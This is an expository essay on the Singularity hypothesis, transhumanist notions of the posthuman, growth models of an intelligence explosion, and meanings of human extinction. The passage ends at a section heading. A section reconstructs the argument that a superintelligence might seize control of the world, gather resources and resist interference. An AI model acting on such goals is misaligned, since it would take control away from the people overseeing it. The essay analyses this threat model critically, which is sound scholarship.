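# The Singularity hypothesis and whether a posthuman future requires the extinction of biological humans

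## The Singularity, the posthuman and the question of extinction

The Singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee or follow. Most people who expect a Singularity think it will come from an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which intelligent systems improve their successors at an increasing rate. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and fixed intelligence. Transhumanists use "posthuman" to mean a being that has gone far beyond those limits.

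To some critics, the word "posthuman" suggests the end of Homo sapiens. Transhumanists mostly reply that they do not mean this. But the two sides are often arguing about different claims, because "posthuman" has two separate meanings and "presupposes extinction" has at least four.

### How transhumanism met the Singularity

The biologist Julian Huxley gave transhumanism its name in 1957. He hoped the whole species would transcend itself, with "man remaining man", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005). The biochemist J. B. S. Haldane had already predicted in 1923 that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and that artificial wombs would become common. By 1929, J. D. Bernal was speculating about bionic implants.

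After the Second World War such ideas appeared mainly in science fiction, and then among small, scattered groups of enthusiasts for life extension, space settlement and freezing the dead for later revival. Max More and Tom Morrow gave these enthusiasts a shared forum by launching *Extropy* magazine in 1988 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. In the mid-1990s many people first came across transhumanism on the institute's mailing list. More wrote the first modern definition of transhumanism in 1990. He went further than Huxley, for whom man remains man, and wanted intelligent life to evolve "beyond its currently human form".

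Bostrom and the utilitarian thinker David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to rid the movement of its reputation for cultishness. The association, now called Humanity+, publishes *What is Transhumanism?*, a set of questions and answers that More, Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and others began writing in 1998. It is the closest thing the movement has to a common statement. *What is Transhumanism?* defines transhumanism as a movement which holds that it is possible and desirable to fundamentally improve the human condition, above all by ending ageing and greatly enhancing people's intellectual, physical and psychological capacities. It also defines transhumanism as the study of the potential benefits and dangers of the technologies needed to do this.

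The idea of the Singularity originated outside transhumanism. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled discussing it with John von Neumann, in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion, and in 1993 Vernor Vinge published an influential paper on the Singularity. Transhumanists had clear reasons to adopt the idea. Human researchers might need a very long time to end ageing or redesign the brain, while a superintelligence, meaning a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in almost every intellectual task, might do so quickly. Many transhumanists would also like to become superintelligent themselves.

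Still, a person can hold either belief without the other. *What is Transhumanism?* treats "singularitarianism" as one current among several, alongside a democratic transhumanism concerned with equal access and Pearce's programme for abolishing suffering. Bostrom reported in 2005 that some transhumanists thought a Singularity likely, while others thought it more probable that artificial intelligence would never bring very sudden change. He added that the transhumanist agenda does not depend on the most radical technologies, because embryo screening, memory drugs, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine would be enough to keep it going.

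Someone could also accept every step of Good's argument, which is a prediction about machines, and dread the result. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came close to this position in 2000, when he called for a halt to research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because he took their future power so seriously. Even if an intelligence explosion would be lethal, that is no objection to a transhumanist who wants a cure for old age and expects no explosion. Transhumanists' intentions, however kind, are also no evidence of what an explosion would do.

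### Bostrom's posthuman

The most exact definition comes from Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. A posthuman is a being with at least one posthuman capacity, and a capacity counts as posthuman if it is basic to a life and goes far beyond the most that anyone alive today could reach without new technology. He lists three such capacities:

- healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in mind and body;
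- cognition, which covers memory, reasoning and attention as well as special faculties such as those for music, humour and mathematics;
- emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and to respond fittingly to situations and other people.

A being needs only one of the three capacities to count as posthuman, but the threshold is high. Jeanne Calment lived to 122 but does not qualify, because her vigour had declined a great deal by then. Bostrom's example of someone who would qualify is a person who feels stronger than ever on their 170th birthday. Emotion is the least clear of the three capacities, and Bostrom concedes that it is hard to say what a posthuman level of it would be.

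Bostrom's definition applies to an individual, whereas extinction happens to a population, so we can't infer from the number of posthumans how many humans are left. He also defines posthumans by what they can do, regardless of what they are made of, so a patient with repaired cells could qualify, and so could a machine with no human past. The patient might well be both human and posthuman. Bostrom says in his conclusion that his definition does not obviously rule out a posthuman remaining a human being, and that the answer depends on how broadly one uses the word "human". In a footnote he adds that the society he imagines need not contain only posthumans.

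Other transhumanist texts define the posthuman slightly differently. *What is Transhumanism?* describes posthumans as "no longer unambiguously human by our current standards", but adds that the word does not imply that no humans remain. Bostrom's earlier *Transhumanist Values* has "a radically enhanced human", which covers the patient but not the machine. In *Is Transhumanism the Most Dangerous Idea in the World?*, the philosopher Sorgner treats the desirability of becoming posthuman as a key premise of the movement, and the "transhuman" as a form in between. These differences matter because, if every living person took the treatment, there might be no unambiguous humans left on the wording that Humanity+ prefers, even though nobody had died.

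Bostrom's essay is also the fullest argument that anyone should want to become posthuman. He argues that some posthuman ways of living would be very good, and that it could be very good for most of us to become posthuman. To support the first claim, he points out that people already spend heavily on health and education, and that the most talented people seem at least as eager as everyone else for more talent. He compares humanity to a tribe that has never left a narrow valley and would be rash to assume that the valley contains everything worth having.

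The second thesis needs more argument, because a person could change so much that she no longer exists to benefit. If an ordinary man, Joe Bloggs, gradually turned into Joseph Haydn, he would lose his memories, goals and personality, and it is hard to see what he would have gained. Bostrom replies that a person becoming posthuman could keep her memories, her projects and many of her relationships, adding new capacities to her old ones gradually and by choice. Children already go through a comparable change as they gain the vastly greater cognitive powers of adults, and we do not think growing up is bad for them.

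The comparison with growing up shows that enormous change need not destroy a person. It is weaker support for any particular technology, since growing up is something billions of people have already done. It also does not show that a species would survive, because a species could lose its last member through a long series of happy individual choices. Bostrom does not claim otherwise. He sorts objections to posthumanity into five levels (it is impossible, it is too difficult or costly, it would be bad for society, posthuman lives would be worse, we could not benefit) and answers only the last two. He expressly sets aside risk and conflict between humans and posthumans. He argues that posthuman life could be good for those who get it, but leaves open whether everyone else would be safe.

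### The other posthumanism

Scholars in literature, cultural studies and philosophy use "posthuman" in a different sense. Ferrando (2013), in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, Antihumanism, Metahumanism, and New Materialisms*, explains that transhumanism and academic posthumanism came to be confused because both took shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, both regard the human as changeable, and both are concerned with technology. Transhumanists inherit the Enlightenment's trust in reason and progress, and Ferrando classes their view as an "ultra-humanism". Academic posthumanists come out of postmodernism and the feminist theory of the 1990s. They oppose humanism because its picture of "the human" ranks people above all other beings and, in practice, never counted women, slaves and many others as fully human.

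Their "post" therefore means after humanism. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) writes that his field does not concern itself with "the supersession of the human", and he classes the popular story in which technology produces a being that supplants us as transhumanism. He is interested in cyborgs and androids as projections of human desires and anxieties, which show how little people agree on what being human is. He notes that some of his colleagues think people whom humanism always excluded may already be posthuman, without any technology.

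Transhumanists, in turn, reject the idea that we could become posthuman by thinking differently about ourselves. *What is Transhumanism?* calls this a confusion, or a corruption of the term, and says that our brains and bodies would have to change. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that the literary scholar Katherine Hayles, whose *How We Became Posthuman* appeared in 1999, has "a completely different concept" in mind.

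The distinction is not entirely clear, because some academic writers enjoy the ambiguity. The theologian Ted Peters, in Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 10* (2023), quotes Hayles as writing that "post" hints that "the days of the human may be numbered". But he also quotes Ferrando's later assurance that deconstructing the human in no way means advocating the destruction of actual humans. Ferrando also opposes giving machines primacy, since she wants no new primacy to replace the human one. An academic posthumanist's claim that the human is over is therefore poor evidence that anybody expects or wants Homo sapiens to die out.

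### Four things "presupposed" can mean

In the same Patheos article, Peters asks whether the transhumanist posthuman will replace the human or merely enhance the human. A critic who answers "replace" and says that the transhumanist future presupposes human extinction could be making any of four claims about biological humans, meaning living members of Homo sapiens with a human body and genome.

1. Extinction is part of the definition. A future does not count as posthuman while biological humans are still alive.
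2. Extinction is an unavoidable effect. The transition would bring it about whatever anyone intended.
3. Extinction is an aim. Advocates want biological humans to make way.
4. Extinction is an accepted price. Advocates neither want it nor think it certain, but they would go ahead knowing that it might happen.

On Bostrom's definition, at least, becoming posthuman does not require human extinction. In an example from his essay, a scientist comes in the night and treats a sleeping person's cells with a therapy that permanently disables ageing. The sleeper wakes in the same human body, now posthuman in healthspan, and nobody else is harmed.

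In another version of the story, the therapy replaces the sleeper's entire genome with a synthetic one, so that whoever takes it is no longer a biological human. If treated people inevitably shed a virus that kills the untreated, extinction is an unavoidable effect, even though nobody wanted it or made it part of a definition. If the makers could easily remove the virus but leave it in because they want the old species gone, extinction is their aim, and they could have avoided it. If they see a one in ten chance of such a virus, hate the thought of it and sell the therapy anyway, they have accepted the risk of extinction, which may never happen.

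Each claim needs its own evidence. We can check a definition by reading it, and we can judge advocates' aims and their willingness to run a risk from what they write and do. Whether extinction is an unavoidable effect depends on biology, economics and how machines behave, so reading transhumanists can't settle it. A critic who misjudges what transhumanists want can still be right about what they would cause.

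The movement's own statement is more comfortable on some of these points than on others. The writers of *What is Transhumanism?* deny that extinction is part of the definition, and they deny that it is the aim: the goal, they say, is to give human beings the option of becoming posthuman, and existing people are not disposable. Asked whether the technologies could cause our extinction, they answer yes. They think it unduly optimistic to put the chance of an existential disaster, before we get the opportunity to become posthuman, below 20 per cent. That number needs careful handling. It takes in nuclear war and dangers nobody has yet thought of, and an "existential disaster" can be a permanent crippling of humanity's prospects as well as its death, so it is no estimate of how likely posthumans are to replace us. It does mean that the question of price was on the table from early on, and that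 transhumanists put it there themselves. (A consensus document also binds nobody, and individual advocates may want things that it disowns.)

Whether biological humans could avoid extinction depends a good deal on how posthumans come about, and transhumanists describe three routes. People could alter their genes and bodies through gene therapy, drugs and anti-ageing treatments whose small effects add up. They could merge with machines, either by connecting their brains to computers or by leaving biology altogether through uploading, which means copying a brain's structure in enough detail to run the mind on a computer. Or engineers could build artificial minds from scratch, and then the first posthumans would never have been human.

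## How an intelligence explosion is supposed to work

Building artificial minds might set off an intelligence explosion, because designing machines is itself intellectual work. I. J. Good made this argument in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would design a better machine than people could, that machine would design a better one still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

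People who quote this passage usually leave out its ending. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The condition is odd because Good seems to have assumed that people would have to ask the machine how to control it, but they could rely on its answer only if it were already docile.

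Good had worried about this for years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) he wrote that handing science and technology to machines might lead to a utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that it was important to give machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) also noticed that the loop might fail because a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement. He suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He wanted only one such machine to exist eventually, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

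The 1965 paper nevertheless opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In 1998, when he was 82, Good wrote in a biographical note for an award ceremony, where it was not read out, that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he called people lemmings. He had lost confidence in the people who would run the loop, but the note doesn't revise his argument for it.

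### Vinge, Kurzweil and Chalmers

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, suggested more ways the loop could start. He thought superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from large networks that "wake up" together with their users, from very close links between people and computers, or from biological improvements to the brain. He compared the speed-up to evolution. Natural selection tests a design by whether the animals that have it survive. People can run the test in their heads, which is thousands of times faster for many problems. He argued that machines that ran it faster still would surpass us by as much as we surpass other animals. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

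In his abstract, Vinge predicts that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". He treats physical extinction as one possibility among several, and perhaps not the scariest. Human-level minds might survive as components of larger systems, some of them with a one-sided dedication that we would regard as madness. The best outcome he could think to ask for was that humans become their own successors, with benign treatment for anyone who stays unaltered. For Vinge, then, the end of the human era means that people are no longer in charge, whether or not they survive.

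Vinge had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building machines. It also looked easier, since evolution had already solved the hardest problems, and he thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested human-computer teams at chess tournaments and direct links between nerves and computer chips. By the end of the paper he was sure only that such projects might give people more options. A reviewer had pointed out that amplified individuals would form a rather sinister elite, and Vinge added that humans carry a long evolutionary history of deadly competition, so an entity built from scratch might be more benign. He did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity, because every advance in automation brings an economic or military advantage, and a country that bans it lets another get there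 first.

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who did most to popularise the Singularity, bases his case more on a trend than on machines designing better machines. His law of accelerating returns holds that each generation of technology provides the tools to make the next, so progress speeds up over the long run, and that when one way of computing nears its limits, as vacuum tubes did, engineers move to another. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he projected human-level AI by about 2030 and a Singularity in 2045, and he expects people to merge with their machines along the way. Such a trend could continue with human engineers doing all the work, and it could end without refuting Good's argument, which requires only that machines become better designers than we are.

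In *The Singularity*, the philosopher of mind Chalmers (2010) sets out the premises that Good's argument needs. He is sceptical of dates extrapolated from hardware, because he thinks the difficulty of finding the right algorithms has held AI back more than a lack of computing power. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

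1. There will be AI, within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

It follows that there will be AI++ (superintelligence), unless some "defeater" keeps intelligent systems from using their capacities. A nuclear war or a decision to stop would be a defeater.

Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on whether the method used to create the first AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Writing software meets this condition, because programmers can nearly always improve a program or extend its training. Sexual reproduction and brain copying also create human-level minds, but improving reproduction does not make children more intelligent, and a more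 faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original.

The third premise is Good's loop. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He admits that this may fail. A 10 per cent gain in one generation might yield 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5. With gains halving like this, intelligence would never rise more than about 21 per cent above its starting point.

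Chalmers also shows that the argument does not require intelligence to be a single thing. It requires a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming skill, and that correlates reasonably well with others we care about, such as doing science or waging war. This makes the claim easier to test, because researchers can measure whether machines are getting better at AI research without first settling what intelligence is.

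### The growth model

Whether the loop explodes depends on whether the researchers improve or multiply faster than research gets harder. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, illustrates this with an AI that writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. Two papers are enough to double the AI's efficiency, after which the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 50% more papers than the last, research still gets harder, but the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the whole infinite series would finish within 8 months.

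Economists write the general case as an equation for the growth of technology:

dS/dt = k · L^λ · S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, L is the amount of research labour, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It equals 1 if doubling the labour doubles the research, and less if researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for equipment. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.

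To close the loop, let the software do the research. Better software means more or better researchers on the same chips, so L is proportional to S. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make this assumption and hold computing power fixed. Putting S in place of L gives

dS/dt = k · S^(1+λ−β)

Each time S doubles, the next doubling requires 2^β times as much effort, and the researchers supply effort 2^λ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If β is smaller than λ the doublings speed up, and if β is larger they slow down. Take λ = 1 and let the first doubling last 12 months:

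| Months needed for | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd doubling | 8.5 | 12 | 14.3 |
| 3rd doubling | 6.0 | 12 | 17.0 |
| 4th doubling | 4.2 | 12 | 20.2 |
| 5th doubling | 3.0 | 12 | 24.0 |
| first ten doublings together | 39.7 | 120 | 295 |

With β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so all the doublings together take 12 / (1 − 0.71), or about 41 months. Ten doublings multiply S by about a thousand, so the first thousandfold improvement takes nearly 40 months and the second takes about five weeks. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and the first thousandfold improvement takes almost 25 years. Software never stops improving in this case, but there is no intelligence explosion. The middle column shows ordinary exponential growth.

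Nobody thinks S would become infinite in month 41. Chalmers notes that finite energy alone would rule it out. There is presumably also a limit to how well software can use a given set of chips, and as software approached that limit, β would rise until the doublings slowed. Training time would slow progress earlier. In the left-hand column, each doubling from the sixth on takes less than three months, so if each one needed a new three-month training run, progress would settle at one doubling every three months after roughly a 32-fold gain. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also shorten training runs, but this helps only if the runs shorten fast enough to keep up with the doublings.

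The model also leaves out hardware. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, distinguish the software loop from two others, in which AI improves chip technology and chip production. Those loops could carry growth past the limits of software, but they require new factories. Realistically, AI capability would rise faster and faster and then level off, and the important unknown is how far above human level that would happen. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had happened to produce intelligence close to the maximum possible.

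### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against this in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level, but he objects to the growth rates the hypothesis assumes. He argues that the claim that an explosion will carry machines as far past us as we are past mice is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence. He gives four further reasons to doubt that its advocates have such evidence.

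Thorstad begins with diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so further progress takes more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to over forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years between 1971 and 2014, but only by increasing their research effort about eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the machines would face the same shortage of easy ideas. Even a small decline in returns becomes large when compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

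All of this is true, but the growth model already includes it as β. Research labour compounds along with difficulty. In the β = 0.5 case, ten doublings make research 32 times harder but supply about a thousand times as much research labour. Thorstad's own chip example shows a similar pattern. Transistor counts doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 21 times, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, which is a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output. In the model, this means λ/β was about 5, well above the threshold for an explosion. If more transistors had meant proportionally more chip designers, Moore's law would have become explosive. They did not, so this objection depends on another of Thorstad's, that intelligence grows much more slowly than the hardware it runs on.

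As evidence, he cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He remarks that if intelligence had kept pace with transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent since 1972. But a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. Chalmers had already conceded that his argument will succeed on some measures of intelligence and fail on others. The measure that matters for the loop is how much AI research a system gets done, and chess ratings are weak evidence about that either way.

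The bottleneck objection is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as it was, the whole process goes only ten times faster. Building factories, mining materials and generating power all take time, and one slow step is enough to hold up the loop. A commenter on a summary of the paper by Harris replied that the inputs to AI can substitute for one another, since researchers who run short of data can use computing power to generate more or look for algorithms that need less. That is partly right, but substitution works badly for computing power because every experiment uses it.

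Thorstad's last point is about physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and engineers can push only so much energy through a circuit before it overheats. He takes the end of Moore's law as a warning that fast growth usually flattens eventually. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues fitted hyperbolic growth, the same kind as in the left-hand column, to the human population and calculated that it would become infinite by 2026. Their curve matched past population well, but the population is now a little over eight billion.

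This is the best point in the paper because it also applies to the arguments on the other side. Chalmers supports proportionality by observing that Turing, who was somewhat better at design than the average person, helped invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that this is a single data point from the very beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. He also doubts that Turing's advantage in design was small. He raises a similar objection to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. Bostrom assumed that constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, which amounts to setting β to zero, but the eighteen-fold rise in chip research shows that β was not zero.

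Thorstad is right that Bostrom and Chalmers had not justified their conclusion, but he goes further and thinks the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. Diminishing returns alone cannot support that. A commenter on Harris's summary cited work by Erdil and Besiroglu in which economic models with strongly diminishing returns still produce runaway growth once AI can replace most workers. A defender of Thorstad's paper replied that it offers diminishing returns as one reason for doubt, never as a decisive obstacle, and that anyone can get an explosion by making the growth assumptions strong enough. That is fair, but settling the question then requires measuring λ and β.

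### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Eth and Davidson use a single number, r, for how many times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. In the model, r equals λ/β, so an explosion needs r above 1. (The worked examples had r = 2 and r = 0.8.) The research group Epoch estimated r for image recognition at 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming. Preliminary work suggested that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition.

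Four of those five estimates are above 1, which is why Eth and Davidson think an explosion is plausible. The estimates are uncertain, though. Epoch used the number of researchers as a proxy for research effort. For image recognition, it measured how efficiently engineers could train a system, but the loop depends at least as much on how efficiently the trained system runs. The range for image recognition also includes values below 1.

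Even a fizzle, in which each doubling takes longer than the last, would be hard to live through. Suppose r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software still improves about thirtyfold within the first year. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series would finish in under three months if no physical limit intervened.

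The weakest point in these estimates is computing power. In the years that Epoch studied, AI companies were adding both researchers and chips. In a software-only explosion, only the number of researchers grows, so a million automated researchers would have to share a fixed supply of chips for their experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third. On that assumption, adding labour alone brings only a third of the return, and r falls below 1. If λ drops from 1 to 1/3 in the worked example and β stays at 0.5, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the last, so progress slows even though ideas are no harder to find than before.

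Eth and Davidson reply that researchers also learn to get more out of each experiment. Nobody knows whether they would learn fast enough, and the growth data can't settle the question because the numbers of chips and researchers rose together in nearly all of it. One proposal in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* is to measure the disputed quantity directly, by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of computing power and seeing how much less the teams with less of it discover.

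AI has begun to help with the research that improves it. Eth and Davidson noted that by early 2025 the best systems could outperform human experts at some AI research tasks with a two-hour limit, although people did better when they had more time. Several researchers told them that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes computer code, had roughly doubled their programming productivity. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published an account in September 2026 of how it was using AI to accelerate its own research.

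Faster programming does not speed up research as a whole by the same factor, so the bottleneck objection is a serious one here. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast. But it would go ten times as fast if AI did 90 per cent of the work, and a hundred times as fast if AI did 99 per cent.

We can't determine β from any of this. The model holds the number of chips fixed, but AI companies keep adding more, so a company whose research speeds up can't credit all of the gain to AI. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers and Turing, that a steep stretch of a curve is evidence only about that stretch, also applies here.

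Still, Thorstad's "uncontroversial" is hard to defend. AI already speeds up some of the research that improves it, and diminishing returns alone do not stop the loop. It is unclear whether β stays below λ for ten or twenty doublings if the supply of chips does not grow as fast as the number of researchers. Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1 depending on how one treats computing power, so the data do not support a confident answer either way.

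People could also stop the loop, regardless of the exponents. Chalmers thought that if anything prevented an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be humans or machines choosing not to continue. Kahn reports that when OpenAI described its progress in September, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. Good and Vinge both expected such appeals to fail because of competition.

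### Where living humans enter the model

The equation dS/dt = k · S^(1+λ−β) has a term for software, two exponents and a constant. The first version included people in L, the research labour, but the step that closed the loop replaced L with S, which removed human researchers from the model. The model also has no term for the size of the human population, so the curve is the same whether eight billion people are alive or none. An explosion could leave everyone alive, and humans could still go extinct by some slower path if β were 1.25 and no explosion happened.

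Getting from the growth curve to human extinction requires further premises, which the best-known argument for catastrophe states openly. Thorstad reconstructs this argument from Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of the Singularity who came to fear it. In this reconstruction, the explosion has to be fast enough for one system to pull ahead of every rival and gain control of the world, and that system has to have goals that leave no room for us. Two further theses are meant to make this likely: that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and resist interference. Each of these claims could be false even if the growth model were true. Skill at AI research might not carry over into power over armies or food supplies, which is Chalmers's question about correlated capacities. Or engineers might succeed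 in giving the machines the aim that Good recommended in 1959.

Chalmers describes four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI+ or AI++: extinction, isolation from the machines, life among them as inferiors, and integration, in which we become superintelligent ourselves. The equation is compatible with all four. He prefers integration, but he expects that keeping up with the machines would in the long run require giving up our biological core, perhaps by uploading. Integration could therefore also leave no biological humans.

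## What would count as the extinction of biological humans

"Extinction" can refer to several events. The last human body might die, our descendants might become a different species, or the human genome might vanish. We might also have no successors, or our successors might lack whatever made us worth preserving. Some of these events can happen without the others, so Chalmers can list integration separately from extinction even if integration leaves no biological humans.

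### The last living human

The simplest test of extinction is whether all members of the species have been destroyed, which is how the EA Forum defines it in *Human extinction*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's wiki. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the same test and points out how strict it is. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Even if the survivors could no longer have children, humans would not be extinct until the last of them died.

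Biologists call a species functionally extinct when it still has living members but can no longer reproduce and recover. Nobody knows exactly where that line falls for humans. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a range of 150 to 40,000 people for the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to persist. (Torres is a philosopher who studies the history and ethics of human extinction.)

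Forecasters sometimes define extinction by population size alone. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected estimates of various dangers from subject experts and people with strong forecasting records, defined it as a fall in population to below 5,000. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to derive the chance that a genetically engineered pandemic, if one happened, would cause extinction. The chance is 0.2 per cent according to the skilled forecasters and 3.9 per cent according to the experts. Because of the 5,000 threshold, both figures include some outcomes in which several thousand people are still alive.

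A head count also doesn't show how extinction happened. Torres separates the process of Going Extinct from the resulting state of Being Extinct. A superintelligence might kill everyone within a week, or it might persuade everyone to stop having children, so that the species died out over about 120 years without anybody dying early. Torres thinks, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is. Derek Parfit thought most of the loss lay in the state. He argued in 1984 that the difference between a war killing 99 per cent of people and a war killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second rules out all future people. That reasoning works only if the survivors can rebuild, so it gives little reason to think that leaving a remnant too small to recover would be much better than extinction.

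### When one species turns into another

A species can disappear without its line of descent ending, if it changes so much over the generations that its descendants belong to a new species. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. The usual example is the non-avian dinosaurs, whose descendants, the birds, are still alive, although many other dinosaur lineages died out.

Whether gene editing could do this to us depends on what a species is, and biologists have no single answer. The best-known criterion is that two populations belong to the same species if their members can have fertile offspring together. This works well enough for populations that are alive at the same time. But nobody can test it between a woman living today and a man who died 200,000 years ago, so palaeontologists go by the shape of the bones. Where the change was continuous, no child belonged to a different species from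 its mother, so the date at which palaeontologists end one species and begin the next is partly a convention.

Other biologists define a species as a lineage that lasts from one split in the family tree to the next. By this definition, if everyone's genes changed together and the population never divided, Homo sapiens would still exist, however much its members had changed. The entomologist Willi Hennig added a rule that a parent species ends whenever it splits, even if one of the branches stays the same. If a group of posthumans stopped interbreeding with everyone else, Homo sapiens would be extinct under Hennig's rule, even if eight billion humans were still alive and healthy. Many biologists reject the rule and say that a parent species can outlive the split, as the brown bear did when the polar bear branched off from it.

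Bostrom doesn't think the species label matters much. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, quotes him as saying that if our descendants could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". He is right that a change of species name harms nobody by itself. But someone who says that humanity "evolved into" posthumans could mean either of two different histories. In one, the whole population changes and no family line ends. In the other, which Torres describes, gene-edited posthumans appear within a generation or two and the remaining members of Homo sapiens then die out.

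### Neanderthals and the loss of a genome

Neanderthals disappeared as a separate population about 40,000 years ago, so by head count they are extinct. Before that, they had children with the ancestors of most people now alive. People whose ancestry lies outside Africa get about 1 to 2 per cent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and people of African ancestry get around 0.3 per cent on average. Different people carry different fragments, which together cover at least a fifth of the Neanderthal genome.

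Hardly anyone concludes that Neanderthals still exist. A genome is the combination of genes in one organism, and no living organism has a Neanderthal's combination.

Conservation geneticists meet the same problem in animals and call it extinction by hybridisation. When the hybrids are fertile, genes from the more common species can spread through the rarer one until no unmixed animals remain. Scottish wildcats, which have bred with domestic cats for generations, are a well-known example. When the hybrids are sterile or weak, the rarer species shrinks because it spends breeding effort on young that leave no descendants. Fertile hybrids are harder to classify, because many of the rare species' genes may survive, and conservationists have to decide how mixed an animal can be and still count as a wildcat.

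A population can vanish through interbreeding without anyone dying early. Suppose that one Neanderthal joined a group for every 49 modern humans, that everyone mated at random, and that natural selection favoured neither side. After enough generations, everybody would carry about 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA and nobody would be a Neanderthal. The real history was more complicated, and competition and small population size probably played a part.

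Edited and unedited people could bring about the same result by having children together until no one carried an unedited genome. That still might not be genetic extinction, which means the end of all living carriers of the human genome. Two unrelated people already differ at several million of the genome's three billion positions. Ten thousand deliberate edits would be far fewer than that, although a few edits can matter more than a million harmless differences. A clear case of genetic extinction would require something more drastic, such as giving everyone a wholly synthetic genome or the end of biological descendants.

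A "carrier" also has to be an organism or something that can grow into one. Laboratories around the world grow HeLa cells, which descend from a tumour that doctors sampled from Henrietta Lacks in 1951. These cells contain a human genome, though a badly rearranged one, but no one would say that humans had survived if only these cells remained.

### Terminal, final and normative extinction

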